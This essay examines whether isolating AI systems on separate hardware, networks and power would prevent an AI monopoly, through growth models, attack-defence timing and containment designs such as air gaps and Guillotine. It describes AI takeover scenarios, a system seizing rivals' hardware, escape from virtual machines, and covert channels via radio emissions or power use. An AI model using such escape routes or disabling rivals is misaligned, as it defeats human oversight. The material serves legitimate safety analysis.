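# Separating AI systems from shared computing power and energy: would isolation prevent one from dominating?

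## The argument that separate machines prevent an AI monopoly

An AI monopoly is lasting control by one AI system, or a coalition of them, over resources that everyone else needs. One proposal for preventing it is to keep powerful AI systems physically apart. Each would have its own chips, network and electricity supply, with no connection to the others' machines or to critical infrastructure such as the public power grid. According to this argument, a system could not take over its rivals' resources because it could not reach them.

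The argument combines parts of several works, most of them written to argue for something else, and has no single founding text. Its sources are a novelist's essays on AI, a risk-analysis paper, a philosopher's short note on world order and a paper that relies heavily on computer security.

### What an AI system physically consists of

A modern AI system is built around a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, repeatedly making slight adjustments to the weights so that its predictions improve. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, but the file still fits on a few ordinary storage drives, and anyone who has it can copy it.

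A model's weights do nothing while they are stored as a file on a drive. To use the model, an operator loads them into the memory of specialised chips, which do the calculations behind each answer. Each loaded instance is a running copy. *Guillotine* (2025), a paper on software for isolating dangerous models, describes the usual setup, in which requests wait in one or more queues and one or more replicas of the model process them. One AI system may therefore consist of thousands of running copies, and isolating it means isolating all of them and the weights file.

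The chips are mostly graphics processors and similar designs that perform many multiplications in parallel. Companies install them by the tens of thousands in data centres, buildings that provide electricity, cooling and fast links between the chips. The largest data centres use hundreds of megawatts. The processing power is usually called compute. Many AI developers rent it from a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that owns data centres and sells time on them to many customers.

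Rented data centres are a shared pool of computing power, and people already compete for such pools. The science fiction author David Brin (2026), in a May update to his book *AIlien Minds*, wrote that Google cannot build capacity fast enough and that its search, cloud and AI research divisions fight one another for new capacity. Human managers are competing in that case, but the worry about AI monopoly is that an AI system could compete for capacity on its own behalf.

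The remedy is an isolated substrate, meaning chips, a network and a power supply that only one AI system can use. Separate hardware stops a system's copies from spreading onto a rival's chips. In a data centre, this would require dedicated machines behind their own locked partition, with no hourly rental. Separate communication removes the network path by which one system could seize another's machines remotely or agree with it on a joint plan. Its complete form is an air gap, the absence of any outside network connection. Separate energy stops a system from depriving its rivals of electricity or gaining a hold over a grid that also supplies hospitals and water pumps. An operator can separate any one of these without the others, so a system with its own chips may still share the internet and a power station with its competitors.

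### What would count as domination

*What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A superintelligent machine or a democratic world republic could be a singleton. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not eventually form one. He does not regard this as bad in itself, since a good singleton could end arms races, but a bad one would bring down the whole civilisation.

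An AI monopoly is a narrower idea than a singleton, because it concerns AI systems and the resources they hold. A coalition of AI systems that controlled most of the world's chips would be an AI monopoly even if states kept their laws and armies. It would become a singleton only if no state could threaten it any longer.

The risk analysts Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, define containment as any measure that restricts an AI so that it does not lead to a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. They take the last term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough for complete world domination. By this definition, an AI behind a perfect air gap would not be contained if it still gained such a lead, for example by persuading its operators to act for it.

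Barrett and Baum distinguish confinement, which is restrictions built into an AI's own hardware or software, from AI enforcement, in which AI systems stop other AI systems from gaining the decisive lead. They also recognise measures that the rest of society takes, but leave these out of their model. Cutting one system off from shared machines is confinement, but a rule that obliges every developer to do the same is a measure taken by society and needs someone to enforce it.

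A market monopoly, in which one firm dominates a market such as cloud computing, is different from one AI system dominating others. Either can exist without the other. A single cloud provider might own most of the world's data centres while hundreds of customers' AI systems run in them, none with power over the others. An AI system might also take control of machines at dozens of companies with modest market shares, without legally owning anything. The two are connected because the more of the world's chips one firm runs under one set of access controls, the more an AI system would gain by getting past those controls. Competition law deals with firms, and its remedies matter here only so far as they also break up that pool of chips.

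### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for separate machines runs as follows.

1. An AI system can dominate others only by gaining a growing share of the resources they all need, above all compute and the electricity to run it.
2. The route to a growing share is a pool on which several systems draw.
3. Isolated substrates close that route.
4. Systems that cannot draw on one another's resources stay near parity in strength.
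5. Therefore none of them comes to dominate.

In a comment on *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (Brin, 2026), a January blog post, an anonymous reader wrote that AI needs computing power and a robust energy system, and that dominance would matter to an AI only if those ran short. This supports the argument by linking domination to resources. But if shortage gives a system a reason to dominate, then a fixed allotment of chips and power is a permanent shortage for any system that could use more. Isolation would take away the system's means of dominating but leave its motive in place, or strengthen it.

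The best support for the claim about pools is in Barrett and Baum, who model how an AI might improve itself into a superintelligence. One way is to acquire more hardware. In a footnote they consider an argument that this would hardly ever happen slowly, because an AI able to reach more hardware than its designers intended could probably reach much or all of the world's hardware at once. They take no position on how probable that is. If the argument is right, there would be little warning in a shared pool, since a system would go from its allotted share to nearly everything in one move, and a barrier that held would be very valuable.

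Whether the barriers would hold is an engineering question, but even perfect barriers would not produce parity. A barrier stops one system from taking another's chips without making the two equal or keeping them equal. If two isolated systems start with the same hardware and one finds a way to do the same work with half the computation, it has in effect doubled its chips without taking any from its rival. *resilience via fragmented power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three advantages that AIs have over people in amassing power: they can live forever, copy themselves easily and improve their own design. Isolation limits the advantage of copying, because extra copies on a fixed set of chips only slow the existing ones down, but it leaves self-improvement almost unaffected.

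Of these writers, only Brin directly calls for creating rough equality between AI systems, and he does not expect separate hardware to produce it.

### Brin's separate individuals

In Wired's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), Brin argues that only accountability among rivals, such as opposing lawyers or competing corporations, has ever restrained kings, thieves and other predators. He expects that human regulators will soon be too slow to follow what AI systems do, but that other AI systems will be able to keep up. He therefore proposes setting AI systems to catch one another.

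AI systems can be rivals only if they are distinct individuals, and Brin names three ways people usually imagine AI that rule this out. AI systems may belong to a few large companies and governments, which he likens to feudalism; copy themselves everywhere without limit, which he likens to chaos; or merge into one despotic whole. He proposes instead that they become "discretely defined, separated individuals of relatively equal competitive strength".

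Each individual AI would have a registered name and a physical home. Because a later generation of AI could forge a purely digital identity, Brin wants every system above a certain level of ability to keep what he calls a Soul Kernel in one specific piece of hardware memory. Customers, institutions and rival AIs could query the kernel to confirm a system's identity, and refuse to do business with any system that lacked one. Weaker systems would need a stronger, registered one to vouch for them. A system that lost its home, because of a court ruling or because the computer's owner disowned it, would have to find another trusted host, offer a convincingly improved version of itself, or live as an outlaw. Systems that exposed a rival's misdeeds would be rewarded with more memory, processing power or access to physical resources.

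Brin's Soul Kernel works like a driving licence and does not confine an AI to one machine. He says most of a system's operations may run far from its home, so his individual AIs would still share data centres, networks and power. In 2026 duncan cairncross, a commenter on Brin's blog, pointed out that a human being runs on one body's hardware, and that it is unclear how an AI without its own machine is an individual. Running each AI on its own isolated hardware would answer that question, but Brin has not adopted this approach.

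In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) adds a condition that the proposal needs. Rewarding winners with compute makes them larger, and after enough rounds the largest would have no equals. He therefore suggests that AIs that grow and also behave well should reproduce by splitting into smaller entities, of a size that keeps the competition fair. He calls this part tricky and expects some systems to cheat, but he does not explain who would make a very strong system split if it resisted.

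Brin keeps the core of this argument in later versions. In his notes on a chatbot's review of his book, *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'* (2026), he insists that AI systems must hold one another to account even after companies and governments have lost control, and that this can work only with individuation and selective reproduction. In an interview, Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he calls for a unique digital licence for every AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own).

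Brin's most serious doubt dates from January 2026. He wrote that AI systems can split into independent units whenever they wish, and that the hard part may be keeping the units apart so that they "truly and sincerely compete". He hopes they will choose to compete, because competitive societies have produced so much more than hierarchies. He also imagines them looking at a universe with no sign of alien civilisations and concluding that concentrated power ends in stagnation. This argument relies on the AIs' judgement and gives nobody else a way to keep them apart. Brin admits that a system that is already a monolith would find diversity inconvenient.

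Brin rejects physical separation as a solution, although it does not depend on the AIs' consent. When a provider began to offer Google's Gemini model on a single disconnected server, he replied that isolating such systems creates "incentives for escape". He makes an evolutionary argument that some systems will eventually escape and all later ones will descend from them. This argument is stronger if there are thousands of isolated systems, because one escape could be enough, than if there are a few heavily guarded ones. It also assumes that an escaped system can find other hardware to run on, which is harder if every other large store of chips is closed to it too.

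### A decentralised alternative without separate hardware

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann (2017) argue for decentralised safety measures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that exceeds people at every intellectual task. Bostrom proposed preventing a sudden takeover by such a system by giving it the right goals beforehand. They reply that anyone with enough control over the first AGI to set its goals also has enough control to prevent the takeover. They argue that developers should use that control to deploy many AGIs at once, for different parties and purposes, in a system of checks and balances with "no one entity being in a position to dominate".

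Proponents of this argument cite civilisation as evidence. They say corporations and states already act as superintelligences of a kind, and the world has largely survived their rivalry. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since a corporation cannot duplicate its staff overnight as an AI might copy itself. Proponents also concede that corporations and states work at human speed on some tasks.

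Peterson and colleagues do not rely on isolation. Even if the first AGI sits in an impenetrable virtual box, they argue, knowledge of how to build one will spread, and someone will release another. The only limits on the new one will be the rules that other computer systems can enforce. They therefore rely on secure software, in which a program can use only what someone has explicitly permitted it to use. Researchers have known most of the techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but industry has not adopted them widely because that would mean rebuilding software worth trillions of dollars.

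### Sufficient, or only a delay?

The numbered argument can support the strong claim that separation is sufficient to prevent an AI monopoly, or the weaker claim that it delays or hinders one. The strong claim holds only if every route to domination requires somebody else's resources, and Barrett and Baum's model gives reason to doubt that. In their model, limits on takeoff can fail in six ways, because an AI may gain more hardware, better hardware or better software, each either quickly or slowly. Separate machines directly affect the two cases of more hardware and may obstruct the two cases of better hardware, since making chips takes factories that an isolated system cannot reach. In the two software cases, the improvement happens inside the barrier.

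Even without a shared pool of computing power and energy, a monopoly could form in two other ways. Bostrom allows that a singleton could form without any merger if all sufficiently advanced individuals came to accept the same values or goals. Machines in separate buildings might come to share values or goals if they were trained by similar methods on similar data. People may also remove the barriers between machines. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post, notes that many near-future scenarios lead to a single centre of power because AI laboratories work closely with a government or are nationalised by one. An owner who wants one large system can also join separate machines together.

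The weak claim is much easier to defend. If taking over a shared pool is the fastest way for an AI system to grow, closing the pool leaves only slower ways, and according to Barrett and Baum, people can still intervene in a slow takeoff. But the claim depends on AI systems being monitored, a condition that the strong version obscures. AI enforcement, Brin's mutual reporting and the checks and balances of Peterson and colleagues all require AI systems to observe one another and act on what they find. They could still do this with separate chips and power, but not if an air gap also cut off communication between them. Human inspectors would then have to monitor them.

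## How one AI system could take over shared computing power

The claim that an AI system could dominate through a shared pool rests on a cycle in which better performance brings more compute, which in turn improves performance. Whether a small lead fades or grows into an AI monopoly depends on how much each round adds.

### How a system gains compute

An AI system can gain computing power through ordinary commerce, without breaking any rules. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how this happens. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems. A more capable model earns its developer more money, and the developer buys more chips and uses them to train the next model, run experiments and run more copies. The paper treats this loop as already at work in individual firms. Developers' revenue has roughly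 tripled each year, although outside investors still pay for most of their spending. A system can therefore gain chips before it has earned the money for them, because investors expect it to improve.

Company managers also move compute towards AI systems. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues read this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, but they think the share is probably still low, since 100 times a tiny share can be small. In this case people reallocated the compute, without any AI system having to seize it.

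A system might also take machines without permission, perhaps in the single jump that Barrett and Baum considered. Growth curves describe only gradual takeovers.

### The growth equation

Let x be a system's effective compute, meaning its chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on them. If growth depends on x itself, a simple equation describes it:

dx/dt = g·x^a

The left-hand side is how much x grows per unit of time. The constant g scales this growth, and the exponent a determines the returns to size. Doubling x multiplies the growth by 2^a.

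Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, g·x^(a−1), which determines how a leader's advantage changes over time. Suppose a leader starts at 2 and a rival at 1, and g is 1 per year for both.

- If a = 1, both grow at the same percentage rate. The leader stays exactly twice as large as the rival, although the absolute gap widens.
- If a = 0.5, the larger system grows at the lower percentage rate. After ten years the leader is at about 41 and the rival at 36, so the ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.14.
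- If a = 2, the larger system grows at the higher percentage rate. After 0.4 years the leader is at 10 and the rival at about 1.7, a ratio of 6. At half a year the formula sends the leader to infinity, while the rival has only reached 2.

For any a above 1, the time to infinity is x(0)^(1−a) / ((a−1)·g), where x(0) is the starting size. *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay entered in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, uses an a of about 1.5, which comes from a fit to the history of world economic output. That history is weak evidence about the returns to any particular AI system. A real system does not reach infinity, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the infinite value as a sign that some limit missing from the equation must take over first. Until that happens, a system that starts larger increases its lead over smaller ones.

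The leader may also have a higher g, for example because its design is better. When a is 1, the ratio of its size to the rival's then grows exponentially. When a is below 1, meaning returns diminish, the ratio settles at (g₁/g₂)^(1/(1−a)), where g₁ is the leader's constant and g₂ the rival's. With a = 0.5 and a 10% advantage in g, the leader ends up 1.21 times as large as the rival.

### A worked example

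In a hypothetical example, two AI systems each start with half of a shared pool of chips, and the ratio of one's share to the other's grows by 10% a month. After 24 months the ratio is 1.1^24, or about 9.8 to 1, and the leader holds 91% of the pool.

Now suppose a barrier permanently gives each system half the hardware, and the 10% is instead a monthly gain in relative software efficiency. After 24 months the leader gets about 9.8 times as much effective compute as its rival from the same number of chips, which is the same ratio as without the barrier.

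| Months | Ratio of leader to rival | Leader's share of chips, shared pool | Leader's share of chips, fixed hardware | Leader's share of effective compute, either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 1.8 | 64% | 50% | 64% |
| 12 | 3.1 | 76% | 50% | 76% |
| 24 | 9.8 | 91% | 50% | 91% |

Separating the systems prevents one from capturing the other's hardware, but not from gaining a lead in software. In a shared pool, the trailing system's share falls from 50 of every 100 chips to about 9. If the systems are separated, it keeps all 50 and can go on running, monitoring the leader and improving its own software.

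The first case is less severe if the pool is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the pool in the example would be about 11 times larger after two years. The rival's share would have fallen to 9%, but that would be about twice the capacity it had at the start.

A steady gain of 10% a month on a rival is also a demanding assumption. It compounds to about 3.1-fold a year. One of the standard estimates Cunningham and colleagues use is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, so the leader would have to make that much progress while its rival made none, or improve more than ninefold a year while its rival tripled. Companies that hire from one another and read the same papers seldom sustain such a large difference in progress for two years.

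### Can software keep improving on fixed chips?

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out why fixed hardware may not stop the cycle. The derivation starts from a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the AI's software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The term β allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Once AI systems can do research as well as people, the labour supply is the number of chips C multiplied by the software's efficiency, so L = C·A. Substituting this gives:

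dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the same growth equation, with a = 1+λ−β and g = δ·C^λ. Software improvement accelerates by itself if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The number of chips affects only g, so giving a system half the pool instead of all of it leaves a unchanged and multiplies the time until each date by 2^λ, which is at most 2. If this model is right, dividing the hardware between two systems only delays a software takeoff.

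The model may be wrong about hardware, however. Cunningham and colleagues contrast two ways of combining software efficiency A with training compute T. In the usual one, capability is A·T, and better software always helps. In the other, capability is min(A, T)·T, so software improvements help only while there is enough compute to use them, and with T fixed, capability stops at T². This case is the most favorable to separation, because two separated systems with equal hardware would reach the same ceiling and the slower one would eventually catch up.

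Some evidence supports this. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for initial training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones. Cunningham and colleagues think this disproves the simple A·T model for progress so far. But they say the pattern could also have arisen because researchers, whose budgets kept growing, looked for algorithms that suit large scale. A system confined to a fixed set of chips would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that suit small scale.

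### Copying and pooling

A lead in software also shrinks when others copy it. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether one country could come to dominate the world economy after AI systems can do all human work. If growth accelerates as economies get larger, the biggest economy could end up with more than 99% of world output. The objection he finds most convincing is that the countries behind can copy what the leader had to discover. He cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying it.

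Barriers between AI systems could help the leader keep its advantage. An air gap that keeps a system off its rivals' machines also stops those rivals from learning its methods, and a 10% monthly advantage lasts longer if nobody can see how it arises. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a posting of the essay on the forum LessWrong, expects leaks and spying to fall sharply even without such barriers once AI systems do the research, because no human employees will know the secrets. Separation would then preserve parity only if people carried improvements across the barrier, for example under a rule that developers must share their methods.

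Davidson also points out that a country with a quarter of world output cannot outgrow a trading bloc that holds the other three quarters, so the leader needs more than half. The same applies to AI systems in the growth equation with a = 2 and g = 1. Suppose one system has 30% of the effective compute and three others have about 23% each. Alone, the leader reaches infinity at 3.3 years and each of the others at 4.3. If the three could combine into one system, they would get there at 1.4 years. Isolation prevents them from combining, so it protects a leader with less than half of the total compute from the only rivals that could overtake it. However, the combined system could itself become an AI monopoly.

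### Does AI-driven improvement compound yet?

All of this depends on the size of a. Cunningham and colleagues' rough answer is that AI progress does not currently sustain its own acceleration. Their main calculation holds compute fixed, so it applies to an isolated system. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

1. The growth of software efficiency relative to the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the value is about 1.
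2. The extra research effort that one more point of AI capability brings. The paper has almost no direct evidence on this.
3. The capability that better software brings, about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points.

The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by 15%.

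The estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.6.

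The estimate is uncertain because the fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and rests on the engineers' own impressions. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But they also say that the return has been rising and that their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

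Other measurements in the paper support this. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. These are large changes from 2025, when an influential METR study found that AI tools reduced engineers' productivity.

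The gains could also run out for several reasons. Research needs experiments, which need chips. By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If extra AI researchers cannot substitute for experiments, they will have to wait for the same chips, and fixed hardware will hold a system back much more than the research model above implies. Some improvements also have a ceiling, since software that already reaches half of its maximum efficiency can only double it. Finally, AI may get better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, without getting much better at anything else. A system with that kind of lead would have a large advantage in the growth equation, but might be no better than its rivals at gaining power over the world.

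*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns more generally that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because they can change later. A value of 0.6 is evidence against a runaway lead today, but it does not show what would happen if a system were much more capable.

### The length of the lead and the speed of the loop

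The same paper emphasises "generation time", which is how long one round of improvement takes. A new generation of chip-making machines can take decades, better initial training takes months, and a change to the software around a model may take seconds. The equation dx/dt = g·x^a treats improvement as continuous, but in reality it comes in steps, and a system cannot reach infinity in finitely many steps, however large they are. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which the paper describes as highly unlikely.

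Generation time also determines how much of an advantage a head start gives. Suppose every round doubles a system's capability and the leader is six months ahead of its rival. If a round takes six months, the leader is one round ahead and twice as capable. If a round takes one month, the leader is six rounds ahead and 64 times as capable, even though the rival is still six months behind and gets the same return from each round. A close race therefore favours many AI systems over one, because when competitors are a few weeks apart, even a fast loop gives the leader little time to use its advantage.

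Separate hardware does not shorten one system's head start. It slows the loop only when a round requires more chips than the system has. A software loop that takes seconds runs as well on air-gapped hardware as on connected hardware.

### Whether the leader can attack in time

Having more capability than a rival is not the same as being able to disable it. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the future is more likely to contain one dominant superintelligence or several. They assume that the first powerful AI will try to disable the others as soon as it can. It succeeds if

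attack time < defence time + lag

Attack time is how long the first AI needs to plan and carry out its attack. Defence time is how long the second needs to protect itself, and lag is how long after the first it started. The time each needs to become capable cancels out because it is assumed to be the same for both.

If an attack takes 6 days, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 60, the attack comes on day 6 but the defence isn't ready until day 63, so one AI almost certainly wins. If the attack takes 30 days and the lag is 15, the defence is ready on day 18 and both survive, with about a 0.3% chance that they don't once uncertainty in the numbers is included. The philosophers also show that someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, should put the chance of a single winner at 92% or higher. These figures demonstrate the method, but the philosophers also argue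 provisionally that attack is likely to take less time than either defence or lag.

By their account, keeping the first AIs off the internet would lengthen both attack and defence. Under the inequality, isolation protects the rival only if it adds more time to the attack than to the defence. People can build physical barriers before any AI is dangerous, so the rival would have that defence from the start. But the model counts anything that permanently disempowers the rival as an attack, and a barrier around the rival's chips does not stop the leading AI from persuading a government to shut the rival down.

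The draft also leads to an argument for isolation. An AI that does not know whether it is the leader is more likely to defend than to attack, because attacking leaves it exposed to a stronger opponent. AI systems that cannot observe one another would have this uncertainty. A single winner is also less likely when there are more AI systems, because an attacker must divide its resources and defeat every one of them. Both results depend on the AIs not bargaining. If they did bargain, hiding their strengths from one another could make conflict more likely, as political scientists have found for states.

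In the basic model, an attack's success depends on timing alone, so a tenfold advantage in effective compute matters only if it shortens the leader's attack or lengthens the rival's defence. Bostrom, by contrast, expects a lead to become decisive when progress speeds up near the end of the race. The philosophers leave open whether a better model would make the chance of victory depend on relative capability.

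### Several AIs restraining one another

The weaker systems might still stop a stronger one together. *“Redundant” AI alignment*, an essay with a small mathematical model, calculates how often this would work. In the model, n AIs each have a capability drawn independently from the same distribution. Each goes out of control with some probability, 5% on average. The others shut down an out-of-control AI when their joint capability exceeds that AI's.

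AIs can lose some of their combined capability when they work together, so the model multiplies the summed capability of M cooperating AIs by M^(−c). When c is 0 they cooperate perfectly, and when c is 1 or more a group achieves no more than its strongest member. Another factor allows for escape being easier than capture. The essay's assumptions favour the escaping AI because it can hide its intentions until the best moment.

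For example, suppose ten AIs of capability 1 face one of capability 3. If c is 0.5 and escape is no easier than capture, the ten have a joint capability of about 3.2 and win. If c is 0.7, they have about 2.0 and lose.

The essay then averages over a range of assumptions. Early on, when the AIs are fairly similar, the probability that one escapes control is at most 15%, with 95% confidence, if there are ten AIs. With 200, it is at most 1%. After improvements have compounded for some time, a few AIs are far stronger than the rest, and the probability is quite likely to exceed 10% even with 200 AIs. Restraint therefore works best before a leader has emerged. The results assume that the AIs' capabilities are independent and that those that escape control do not help one another, so collusion would increase the risk.

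In this model, separation stops a leader from taking its rivals' hardware, which slows the growth of the capability gaps that make restraint fail. But AIs that cannot communicate or reach one another's machines also cannot easily act together, which pushes c towards 1. If c reaches 1, only the most capable AI matters, and the others cannot stop it. If each AI has a 5% chance of going out of control, the danger is then 5% whether there are ten AIs or 200, and higher if escape is easier than capture.

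## Separating the hardware, from virtual machines to air gaps

In the growth models, a barrier between two AI systems either holds or does not exist. In practice, engineers can choose from a range of barriers. The weaker ones divide up a computer that several systems share, and the strongest cut a system off from every outside network. Stronger barriers reduce what the systems share, but they cost more.

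### Containers and virtual machines

The lightest barrier is a container, which uses almost no extra computing power. It packages a program with the files it needs, and the operating system limits which files, memory and network connections the program can use. This stops the program from reading other programs' data or using up the whole machine. Most cloud software runs in containers, and AI companies often use them to run code that their models write. But all the containers on a computer share the same kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel puts all of them at risk.

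A virtual machine gives a program its own complete operating system. Software called a hypervisor divides the physical computer among several virtual machines, which is how cloud providers rent one server to several customers. This usually slows the server by a few percent. The customers still share the hypervisor, the processor and the memory chips. As the computer scientists James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali explain in *Guillotine*, a processor's caches and other internal parts keep traces of recent work, which a program in a virtual machine can use to learn about the hypervisor.

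Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, searched a public database of security flaws. Every major product of both kinds they checked had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years, and they expected many more to come to light. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quoted a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain an AI agent skilled at hacking.

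Even if virtual machines were flawless, the AI systems running in them would still draw on the same pool of hardware. The operator can give any system a larger share by changing a setting, and an AI system that gained the operator's access could do the same.

### Dedicated machines

An operator can instead give each AI system whole computers. Data then cannot leak between systems through a shared processor, and one system's heavy workload cannot slow another down. The systems still share the data centre's network, administrators and electricity. Cloud providers sell dedicated machines at a higher price, mostly to customers with strict security rules. The largest training runs fill entire clusters anyway.

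The main cost of separation is idle capacity. Suppose ten AI systems each need 1,000 chips at their busiest and 400 on average. If each has its own hardware, their owners must buy 10,000 chips in total. A shared pool that spread the work evenly could need little more than 4,000. Separation would require up to 2.5 times as many chips, so the owners would have a continuing reason to merge the hardware again.

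A large AI system also needs many computers working together, so its dedicated hardware is a cluster. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues expected that most sandboxes (tools that restrict what a program can do) would need considerable adaptation to work on clusters, which they were not designed for.

### Filtered networks and one-way links

A filtered network lets a system connect only to approved addresses, so it can still do useful work without being able to contact arbitrary machines. Almost every company uses some filter of this kind. The equipment is cheap, but the list of addresses is expensive to maintain. A list that is too short stops people from working, while a long one includes services connected to the rest of the internet. Two AI systems still share any service that is on both of their lists.

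A one-way link is hardware with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data cannot flow back. Power plants use such links to send readings out without letting commands in. They suit AI systems less well, because an AI system is useful only if questions go in and answers come out. An inward link can deliver data and software, but returning answers takes a second, outward link. Together the two links form a two-way connection again, though one that is easier to inspect. Ordinary network software also expects the receiver to confirm each message, so one-way links need special software and often send the same data several times.

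### Air gaps

An air gap removes a system's connection to outside networks. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use air gaps for classified work, and the disconnected Gemini server that Brin criticised is a commercial example. The system can still share a building, a power supply, suppliers and staff with others. Staff must carry in every update by hand, and specialists cannot make repairs remotely.

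In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy warned that an air gap is harder to maintain than it sounds, because developers may create unintended connections to work around technical problems. Computers also give off radio signals that can carry information. Shielding exists, but mainly armed forces use it. In their 2017 paper, they added that an AI could send messages by varying its power use. A private power supply would therefore not only protect the grid but also prevent outsiders from reading those changes from it.

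### The containment proposals of 2016 and 2017

Before 2016, most work on containing AI assumed a superintelligent AI and proposed very strict measures, such as allowing it to answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Babcock and colleagues thought developers would not accept such measures, and asked what could protect an ordinary laboratory testing an AI it did not fully understand.

Their example is an AI that learns to play a Super Mario game for the highest score. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and reach scores that are impossible in normal play. An AI that explored every bug might escape the game, and then the program running it, only because each step raised its score. The laboratory would want to test whether the AI behaved like this, but the test itself might be unsafe.

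They set six requirements for a container, a word they use for the whole protective system and not only for the software packages described above. It must

- block unintended channels in and out,
- protect logs from tampering,
- shut the AI down reliably when a check fails,
- let researchers repeat a run exactly,
- restore the hardware to a clean state after each test, and
- keep simultaneous tests from communicating.

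An air gap helps with the first of these but does little for the rest. The clean state matters especially in a shared pool, where one AI system may run on chips that another has just used. An AI that could alter a machine's built-in software might leave changes that affect the next system to use it.

The 2017 guidelines sort containment measures by cost. Light containment, such as firewalls and virtual machines, is about as easy to adopt as a software library. Medium containment, such as specialised hardware, raises costs but keeps them within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment, such as putting the data centre in a very inaccessible place, can make an AI much less useful. Babcock and colleagues expected responsible developers to accept medium measures but not heavy ones, because anyone who adopted heavy measures would fall behind competitors.

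This is a serious problem for a proposal that relies on parity. If one developer isolates its system and the others do not, the isolated system falls behind, and the barrier produces the inequality it was supposed to prevent. The guidelines also treat containment as a temporary measure until researchers can build AI systems that do not need it. To prevent an AI monopoly by separation, the barriers would have to last as long as the systems do, and developers would have to pay for them the whole time.

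### Guillotine's separate overseer

Mickens and colleagues propose a design, also called Guillotine, that separates a model from the software that supervises it. The supervising software runs on its own processor cores with its own memory, and the model's cores have no physical connection to that memory. The supervising software can pause the model, inspect and change its state, or turn it off. Since the two never use the same cores, the model cannot learn about the supervising software from traces left in a shared core.

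The model cannot use a network, a disk or a graphics processor directly. It writes each request to a small area of memory that it shares with the overseer, which checks the request before carrying it out. Mickens and colleagues have not measured how much this would slow a model down, though they accept that it would make models more expensive to run.

The hardware also prevents the model's cores from creating or changing executable code, which aims to stop the model from improving itself while it runs. Plain hardware separation, by contrast, does almost nothing to limit software improvement. But Guillotine covers only models that have finished training. A developer could still ask the model to write a better successor, approve the code and train the new model elsewhere.

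Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

1. Standard: the model sends and receives data under the usual checks.
2. Probation: the overseer restricts some of the model's inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed records.
3. Severed: the model loses every channel, but its cores stay on so that the overseer can examine them.
4. Offline: all the cores lose power, and the network and power cables disconnect in a way that staff can reverse.
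5. Decapitation: the system damages the cables, so that staff must replace them before the model can run again.
6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment.

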